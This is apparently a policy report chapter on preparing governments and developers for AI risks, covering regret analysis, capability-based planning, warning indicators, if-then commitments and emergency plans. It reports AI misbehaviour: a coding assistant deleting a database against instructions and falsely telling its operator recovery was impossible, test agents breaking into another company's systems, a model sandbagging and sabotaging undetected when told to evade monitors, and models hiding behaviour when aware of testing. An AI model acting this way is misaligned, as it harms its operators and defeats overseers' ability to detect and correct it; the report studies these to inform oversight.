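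It is probably best to test the plan in every scenario without assigning the scenarios probabilities, and only then ask for forecasts of particular events, such as whether British unemployment will pass 8% before 2030. High unemployment occurs in both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so a rise in the forecast probability would be a reason to start setting money aside for the retraining scheme, even if it is unclear which of the two is coming.

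## Choosing countermeasures that work in many futures

Scenarios can show where one plan is weak, but a government also has to choose between plans. It could pay for stricter rules for developers, better computer security, backup generators or a fund for victims, but it can't afford as much of each as its supporters want. Officials can compare the options more easily once they know at what point each would interrupt a harm.

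### Where each countermeasure acts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI system, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously (or it acts dangerously without a user), a first harm follows, and then wider damage follows. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write convincing emails to a company's staff and get into the company's computers. If the company makes weapons, the first harm is the theft of its designs, and the wider damage comes when the criminal sells them to a foreign government.

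People can intervene before each step. The developer can train the model to refuse, or offer it only through a service that the developer monitors. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, teach them to spot fake emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that if the criminal gets in anyway, the stolen designs are less useful to the buyer.

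The table sorts some measures against two other threats in the same way.

| Class | AI-assisted attack on a hospital | AI systems outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the dangerous system or use | The developer releases a model with strong hacking skills in stages | Regulators limit automation of high-stakes decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy |
| Defend against it | Security teams use AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do | People must approve certain decisions, and auditors check others |
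| Limit the damage | Backup power keeps the wards running | Automatic circuit breakers cut the systems off |
| Recover | Engineers restore the hospital's systems from a rehearsed plan, and a fund compensates victims | Authorities remove hidden copies before they reconnect the network |

Most of these examples come from Bernardi and colleagues, who group the last two classes together as remedies. Separating them is useful because a generator has to start within seconds, while restoring a hospital's records can take months. The circuit breakers and the search for hidden copies come from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

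A measure's class depends on where it takes effect. A prison sentence comes after the crime, but it counts as prevention because its main purpose here is to deter other people. Preventive measures can also act outside the AI system. For example, Bengio and colleagues list screening orders for synthetic DNA among the measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker regardless of which chatbot helped with the design.

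Prevention that relies on controlling developers gets harder as a given level of AI capability becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3, an early language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. The most capable systems are still expensive to build, but the cost of a given dangerous ability usually falls quickly. Restricting that ability therefore often gives people time to put the other three classes of countermeasures in place, which is partly why Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release. Restrictions also hinder good uses, such as a vaccine researcher's questions about virology.

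The later classes have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work against AI harms.

Some ways of limiting damage would do a lot of damage themselves. Stopping an AI system that had spread widely might mean shutting down networks or even power stations, and Gruetzemacher warns that a long power outage could threaten people on life support and break supply chains. Governments could reduce that harm by securing food, medicines and backup power in advance. Leaders who knew the country could get through a shutdown would be more willing to order one. The same supplies would help after a solar storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so their value would not depend entirely on one theory about AI.

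### One decision in three futures

In this invented example, a government is choosing between three levels of preparation. It can do nothing, or it can buy a narrow package against AI-assisted cyberattacks, the threat it understands best. It can also buy a broad package, which protects less against cyberattacks but also pays for backup power, disease surveillance and a team trained for any AI crisis. Officials consider futures in which AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates sharply.

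The first figure in each cell is the total loss, including the cost of the package, on a scale where 100 is what an unprepared country would lose in a take-off. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is the difference between that loss and the loss under the best choice for that future.

| Preparation | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret | Expected loss at 70%, 25% and 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
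| None | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (60) | 60 | 15.0 |
| Narrow | 10 (10) | 15 (0) | 90 (50) | 50 | 15.3 |
| Broad | 15 (15) | 25 (10) | 40 (0) | 15 | 18.8 |

Under the minimax regret rule, officials choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, without needing probabilities for the possible futures. That option is the broad package, because its largest regret is 15 and the others' are 50 and 60.

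Officials who prefer to use probabilities can, for each option, multiply the loss in each future by the chance of that future and add up the results. If they give the slow future a 70% chance, the continued one 25% and take-off 5%, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss, slightly below that of the narrow package.

The best choice changes quickly as take-off becomes more likely. If the other two futures stay in the same ratio, doing nothing is best until the probability of take-off reaches about 7%, the narrow package is best from there to about 11%, and the broad package is best above that. Officials therefore need to agree only on whether the probability is above or below 11%. Even so, they may not manage to agree. Worried and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk for weeks, and estimates as far apart as theirs would often fall on opposite sides of such a threshold.

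A serious weakness of minimax regret is that a single extreme future can determine the choice. If the officials leave take-off out of the table, the largest regrets become 25 for doing nothing, 10 for the narrow package and 15 for the broad one, so the narrow package wins. Someone still has to decide whether take-off is plausible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability even without a number attached.

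The result is less sensitive to the price. If the broad package cost 15 points more in every future, its largest regret would be 30 and the narrow package's would be 35, so officials would still choose the broad one. If it cost 20 points more, they would choose the narrow one.

A no-regret measure is one worth having in nearly every future considered, and no option in the table strictly qualifies. A government that adopts the broad package and then sees AI progress slow down has wasted 15 points. Most measures called no-regret would be better described as low-regret, since they use some money or attention that could have gone to another measure. A single figure for total loss also doesn't show who bears the loss. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that governments should consider how AI's harms are distributed when they build resilience, and a package that protects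 only the capital city could look good in a table like this.

### Robust decision making

Real plans depend on many more uncertainties than a small table of three futures can show. In robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts test a plan in as many futures as practical, often thousands in a computer model. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They finish with a plan that performs tolerably in most futures and a description of the conditions in which it would still fail.

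The analysts might find that nearly all of the broad package's failures occur when AI progress stalls during a recession and ministers stop paying to maintain the equipment. The government could then buy the cheap parts now and delay buying the generators until there were signs of faster progress. The analysts would not have seen this option in the first table, because it treated the package as a single purchase.

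Planners have used this and related methods in American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection. The Dutch can model how water moves, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how an AI crisis would unfold, so people probably have to do much of the testing themselves with written scenarios.

### Capability-based planning

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried to identify countermeasures that would help governments in many possible futures. They used capability-based planning, in which planners ask what a government would need to be able to do across many scenarios instead of preparing for the most likely one. To show the danger of narrow plans, they cite pandemic influenza, which topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with Covid-19.

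The researchers chose four kinds of AI threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological harms, and cyber harms. For each, they picked three binary axes and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The axes for cyber harms were whether someone intended the outcome, whether few or many people had access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they took the most severe one. The paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

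They also listed 65 response capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For every response capability in every scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then give two scores from 1 to 3.

In one of the paper's scenarios, an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud servers. The right-hand column gives invented ratings for a government that wants to cut off those servers.

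| Criterion | What raters decide | Cutting off the servers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes |
| Deployable | Could a competent government do it in time without special preparation? | No, because officials don't know which companies to call |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes |
| Effectiveness | From 1 (makes no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) | 3 |
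| Externalities | From 1 (costs only money and effort) to 3 (does lasting harm, or harms people who faced little of the risk) | 2, because other customers lose service |

The ratings depend on when the government acts, so the raters divide each scenario into moments and find the first one when the action is needed, a well-meaning government would agree to it, and it would reach its target. Cutting off the servers an hour after the escape might end the crisis, but a week later the model could have copies in several countries.

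Decision makers then apply a rule that reflects what they care about most. Mengesha and colleagues tried five.

| Rule | A response capability passes in a scenario if it... | Cutting off the servers |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe externalities | Passes |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe externalities | Passes |
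| Do-no-harm | is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort | Fails |
| Load-bearing | is at least partly effective and has no substitute | Passes |
| Worst-case | passes the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens human survival | Depends on the scenario |

A response capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes. Ministers who disagree about priorities can use the same ratings and change only the rule for passing, which takes much less work than starting again.

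The method gives no scenario extra weight for being likely, but as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, the number of scenarios about each risk acts as a hidden weight. A library with eight scenarios about biological harms and eight about loss of control gives the two equal weight. Since the library has no scenarios about mass unemployment, a government that followed its rankings would never fund the retraining scheme.

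### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 response capabilities. Coordination, which meant mobilising a government's institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked first under most rules. If that result holds up, governments could start on coordination before they agree on how likely a crisis is or how much risk to accept.

The ranking changed when the team counted only decisive actions. Containing AI systems already in use passed this stricter test in 32% of scenarios, more than any other response capability. Mobilising institutions is useful almost everywhere but rarely ends a crisis by itself, and it passed in only 4% of scenarios, or about one in the library.

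Some of coordination's lead may come from how the team rated response capabilities. For each one, raters assumed that whatever it hands work to was already in place. A coordinating body therefore got credit for passing instructions to people who could carry them out, even if no government has such people yet. This assumption makes it easier to judge each capability separately, but it probably inflates the ratings of those that depend most on others.

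That matters most for loss of control, where one scenario needed 12 of the 13 response capabilities at once. The team concluded that a single gap could make the whole response fail. If so, a ranked list is a poor guide to preparing for loss of control, because a government that buys only the top three capabilities may gain almost nothing. The same three could help a good deal in a biological crisis, where fewer are indispensable.

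The team also measured, for each threat, the gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could do without preparing. The gap was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological harms and 36% for cyber harms, where existing health and security agencies could already do part of the work.

Mengesha and colleagues present all these figures as illustrations of what the method could produce. They call their collection of ratings "arguably underpowered", treat the ranking as tentative and don't claim it is representative. The team members did the rating themselves, and nobody rated any response capability more than twice. Governments have never attempted many of these actions, so the scores for whether the actions would work are informed guesses. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments from each person,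 with up to five judgements in each. The team tested language models as additional raters, but says someone would first have to check them against experts.

The ratings also assume a generically competent government. A country using them would need to find out what its own institutions can do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, a 2025 paper that builds on work by Bernardi and colleagues, proposes ways to measure this. The matrix also doesn't cover when to invest.

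The pilot's main practical advice is to name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check its contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. This costs so little that even weak evidence justifies it. A government considering spending billions based on the rankings should first pay for a full set of ratings.

### Anticipation and resilience

Planners also disagree about how much to spend on preventing dangers and how much on getting better at coping with them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he defended resilience against people who wanted proof that a technology was safe before anyone used it.

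Wildavsky argued that people learn by making mistakes, so a society that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error can't learn or do anything new. Possible harms also far outnumber those that have happened, so a government that tries to guard against all of them uses up the resources it would need to deal with a surprise. It also hands the work to a few large organisations that are likely to make the same mistake. Wildavsky wanted society to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the others as they came. For energy, that meant keeping a variety of sources so that no single failure would be crippling.

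Wildavsky developed the argument in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), where he added that richer societies tend to be safer and that they became rich partly by taking risks. Martin Katzman, who reviewed the book for the *Cato Journal*, largely agreed but pointed out that good risk managers use both strategies. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic. When a technology is unfamiliar and nobody can predict what will go wrong, a general ability to respond may be a better use of resources.

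Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models or restricting access will be enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't contain enough information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. The developer can make the model refuse both or help both. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud without stopping the marketing, and they also work against fraudsters who write their own emails.

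They reject calculations like the expected losses in the table because there are no comparable past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their "no regret" policies include more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and support for a free press.

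They are less sure about encouraging competition and the open release of models. Both would spread power more widely if AI remains an ordinary technology, but they could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice fits competition policy better than open releases, which nobody can reverse.

### Harms that nobody can undo

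Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can correct it. Gruetzemacher sorts cases of loss of control by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A government can plan to contain the system and repair the damage if control can be regained, but otherwise only measures taken beforehand will help. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without a code from an authorised person, and power stations that people can shut down by hand.

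Gruetzemacher calls these measures resilience, although Wildavsky would probably have called them anticipation, since someone has to foresee the danger and block it. They disagree less than their terms suggest, because Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

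The disagreement is about which AI harms are of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that organisations try a system on minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, so a system that took its orders too literally would fail long before it could do great damage. This is a good argument about clumsy systems, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well until it has enough power, and models have become better at telling tests from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem and that better AI also helps people detect it, though nobody has yet shown that detection will keep up with deception.

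A harm can become permanent without superintelligence. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of automation that puts many people out of work at once. If governments let the disruption continue, the resulting poverty and unrest could be much harder to deal with than the initial job losses.

Waiting is risky even for harms that people can undo. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank that wants to avoid heavy regulation, argues that a wait-and-see approach will fail for many AI risks because countermeasures take time to develop. This applies to resilience as much as to prevention, since resilience measures such as a hospital's backup generator must be in place before they are needed.

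With these invented losses, the choice of package depends heavily on whether recovery is possible. Minimax regret favoured the broad package because it reduced the loss in a take-off from 100 to 40. If a take-off left little to recover, the same generators and emergency team might reduce the loss only to 95. The largest regrets would then be 25 for doing nothing, 15 for the broad package and 10 for the narrow one, so officials would choose the narrow package. They would choose the broad package only if it brought the take-off loss below 75. Before paying for resilience as insurance against the worst future, officials should ask for evidence that it would work there and compare it with measures that make that future less likely.

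Wildavsky's approach is better for smaller harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends learning from the AI-assisted cyberattacks of the coming months to prepare for more dangerous ones. After each attack it survives, a company can see which of its defences failed.

Some measures are worth having on either view. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. If a water company can still run its pumps by hand, it can keep supplying a city after a cyberattack and switch off an AI controller it no longer trusts.

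## Setting warning signs and agreeing what they trigger

A water company can practise running its pumps by hand without waiting for a warning sign, but stopping the training of an AI model or disconnecting a data centre costs too much to do on a hunch. The people responsible therefore need to agree beforehand what evidence would justify it. They have to choose a warning sign, set the level that triggers action, and name someone who must act.

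### Canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find early warning signs for AI. They would ask experts which advances have to come before a dangerous capability, because they thought that asking when it will arrive gives officials little to watch for.

1. List the milestones. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists name human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
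2. Draw a map. The experts join the milestones with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible.
3. Pick the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

To illustrate the method, they used interviews with 25 experts about what kept AI from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They drew the map themselves and picked three canaries. One was flexible memory, which on their map would make it possible to learn continuously and revise old conclusions. The others were breaking information into separate, reusable parts and reasoning about things nobody can see, such as other people's intentions.

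It would be hard to tell when any of these had arrived. Even after AI's large advances since 2021, two competent researchers could disagree about whether it has flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone's other example, election manipulation, is easier to use. People who run online campaigns might report that voters stop talking to a bot once they recognise it as one. A social media company could then measure how long people keep talking to suspected bots.

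Drawing the map could help developers decide which research to do next, but the map may be wrong. The method starts from a danger that somebody has already identified, so it can't replace a search for new dangers.

### What makes a sign useful

A good warning sign is observable, meaning that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it had appeared. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This sign is fairly concrete, but people could still disagree about what counts as half. Frontier AI companies also hold the best data, and Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share it because of competition and the prospect of regulation.

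The sign also has to be early enough to leave time for the response. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, gives two alternative signs that AI can improve itself without people. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is AI producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, perhaps four weeks each, for several months. OpenAI labels the second a lagging indicator. If confirming it takes three months, the company could be three generations further on by then.

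A warning sign should be hard to game, so that neither a developer nor a model can hide it while the danger remains. Public benchmarks are weak in this respect because their answers leak into training data. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

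Finally, people need to agree in advance what they will do if a warning sign appears. Otherwise, they will start arguing about it when they should be acting.

### Indications and warning

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning to spot preparations for an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), applies this method to AI. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviours to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours.

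The seven proposed indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal the developers did not intend, and drifting from safe behaviour over time. These indicators determine a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours has appeared anywhere |
| 1 | They appear only in research or controlled tests |
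| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same behaviour |
| 3 | Incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, or two indicators occur together |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread; one case combines three or more indicators; AI conceals its actions strategically; measurable harm occurs |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

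The levels are hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that recovery was impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. But they also count it as deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved concealment and harm. All of these are on the list for Level 4. The definition doesn't make clear whether an incident must meet every condition on that list, so an official who had promised to act at Level 3 would not know whether to act.

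All seven indicators have already appeared somewhere, so officials would learn more from how often they appear and whether they appear in real use. Some of the findings behind them are also weak evidence of loss of control. For example, a study of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code found security flaws in about 12% of them. Human programmers write insecure code too, so these flaws would appear even if people had AI fully under control.

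Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level AI is at now, and they leave specific countermeasures to later publications. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Anyone who adopts the scale should therefore attach the main actions to Levels 2 and 3.

### Acting on alarms that are mostly false

Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a particular danger is developing. They have a sign that appears in 80% of cases in which the danger is real and in 5% of cases in which it isn't. All the figures in this example are illustrative. In 1,000 such cases, these would be the results:

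| | Sign appears | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is real | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No danger | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The danger is real in 16 of the 65 cases with an alarm. An alarm therefore raises the probability that the danger is real from 2% to about 25%, and about three in four alarms are false.

Acting on such an alarm can still be worthwhile. Suppose that acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 20. Acting is then worthwhile whenever the probability of the loss is above 5%, because 5% of 20 is 1. At 25%, acting averts an expected loss of about 5. Without the sign, the probability is 2% and acting would avert an expected loss of only 0.4, so officials should wait. The false-alarm rate could rise from 5% to about 31% before ignoring the alarm became the better choice. This supports Cremer and Whittlestone, who would rather spend slightly too much on watching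 false canaries than miss a real one.

Expensive actions need stronger evidence. If acting cost 10, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 50%, and one alarm would not be enough. A second alarm with the same accuracy would raise the probability to about 84% if the two alarms' errors were independent. Officials could order extra tests after the first alarm and halt a project after the second. Sarma and colleagues also recommend combining several imperfect signals. But two tests are hardly independent if a model can recognise both in the same way, just as the power company's three safeguards were not independent because they relied on the same map.

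### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky described a way to turn such triggers into promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer commits to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying release or development if those protections are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help.

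People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a commitment like this. With the figures above, anyone who puts the initial chance of danger between about 0.3% and 5% should wait for now and act if the sign appears, so people whose estimates differ fifteenfold can support the same plan. But the worried forecasters, at 20%, would act immediately, and the sceptical ones, at 0.1%, would not act even after the sign appeared.

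Developers' safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. OpenAI's has two thresholds for each kind of capability it tracks. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and the company must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger, and the company then needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. Bengio and colleagues found that most such measures remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them law.

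A company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. It also said that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the strongest safeguards required action by the whole industry or by governments. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for everyone, and adds regular public reports on risk.

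Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, told *Time* he was worried that losing clear thresholds could let danger build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but the company could have foreseen competition when it made its original promise. Its commitment to pause stopped applying when competitors were pressing ahead, which is when such a commitment is most useful.

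### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework would rate a model Critical in cybersecurity if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet written that standard.

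In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved security. The pause covered part of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August, while the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

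| What the framework called for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development until the company has specified Critical safeguards | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter controls, and continued work that did |
| Protect the model during development | Isolated and encrypted it, and monitored all its use of tools |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Was still promising an update on 18 August |
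| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | Judged its own safeguards sufficient |

OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is how a trigger should work. It delayed a valuable product and published the reasons. But on a strict reading, the framework called for a halt to development, and OpenAI only restricted it. The company could reply that the halt applied only once it had confirmed the rating, and that by then it had the safeguards. OpenAI did explain that those safeguards had to prevent criminals from using Astra for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It did not say in the announcement how well they had to work, so outsiders had no standard to check the results against.

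Some of those results were encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added other layers of protection and at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

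OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring was one of the safeguards the release depended on. When researchers told Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws. The Critical threshold changed how OpenAI secured and released its models, and delayed them by weeks, but did not stop them.

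### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Outside evaluators test a model if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and suitable testers are available.

This gives the company a conflict of interest. It loses time and money if it finds that a model is over the threshold, while other people would suffer much of the harm if it missed a danger. OpenAI rated Astra Critical against its commercial interest, which is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI also judged that the safeguards were good enough, and that judgement mattered more to its revenue.

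Some evaluators have begun working inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

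An embedded evaluator can see things an outside tester would miss, such as a training run that should have stopped. That makes it harder for a company to cross a threshold quietly. But these evaluators depend mainly on publicity, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can compel the bank to act. The arrangements are also too new to have a track record. A good early test would be whether an evaluator publishes a finding the company dislikes and keeps its access.

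### How warning signs fail

Developers can change a threshold before a model reaches it. OpenAI's first framework covered persuasion, with a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act on certain beliefs. The 2025 version dropped the category. OpenAI argued that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that OpenAI should still do its part even if the problem also needed a wider response.

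The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These are useful limits, but a series of such adjustments could still leave safeguards much weaker across the industry.

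Some changes to thresholds are improvements, since a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing. If a company applied each change only to models it had not yet begun to test, it could show that it was not making the change just to avoid a test result.

A warning sign can disappear while the danger remains if a model recognises that it is being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe research by OpenAI and Apollo in which models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the lack of failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

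In the illustrative example, suppose that models sometimes recognize they are being tested, so the warning sign appears in only 20% of dangerous cases instead of 80%. Seeing the sign still raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 7.5%, enough to justify acting. But not seeing it lowers the probability only to 1.7%, compared with 0.4% before. Officials should therefore still take a bad test result seriously, but be much less reassured by a good one.

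People can also ignore an alarm that works. If three alarms in four are false, there is about a 42% chance that the first three all will be, and the official in charge may have stopped listening by the fourth. Publishing the expected number of false alarms at the start helps keep people from treating the first few as proof that the sign is useless. A named person also needs the authority to act. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied gave no one the job of pausing an AI developer's own systems.

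OpenAI has a better rule for monitoring its research systems. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Someone who is unsure, or too busy to investigate, therefore has to stop the work. The drawbacks are that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that false alarms can interrupt work unnecessarily. Governments could copy the rule for their own triggers, with a deadline of days instead of minutes.

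## Writing an emergency plan for an AI crisis

OpenAI's 30-minute rule can work inside one company, where engineers know who is allowed to stop an experiment. A crisis that also involves regulators, cloud providers and foreign governments has no chain of command unless someone has written one down. An emergency plan has to specify what counts as an emergency, who detects it, who must be told, who decides and under what legal power. It also has to specify how to contain the system, who speaks to the public and how the emergency powers end.

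Developers and governments had settled little of this by 2025. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Governments and developers also lacked a common way to analyse such incidents. In the summer of 2026, several real incidents tested the existing arrangements.

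### What counts as an emergency

Somani and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Gruetzemacher's narrower definition also requires control to be extremely costly or impossible to regain. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an official could reasonably have declared an emergency under the first definition, but probably not under the second, because Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion themselves.

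The narrow definition is useful for planning against catastrophes, but it is hard to apply in the first hour, when nobody knows how difficult it will be to regain control. A plan could instead use facts that people can check quickly. For example, officials might convene a crisis team if an AI system is acting on computers it has no permission to use and its operator cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped. They would need much stronger evidence before using exceptional powers.

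China has gone furthest in putting AI on a national list of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) also describes guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guidelines sort incidents at generative AI services into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, the same four phases as China's emergency law.

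That gives Chinese officials a structure that most countries lack. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, while measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development remain underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards.

### Who notices first

Wasil and colleagues proposed three ways for the US government to learn of problems early: regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors stationed at the companies. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried about a new system but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. A hotline would be a cheap remedy for that, but it would not help if the employees with the evidence thought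 it was unimportant, as seems to have happened at OpenAI.

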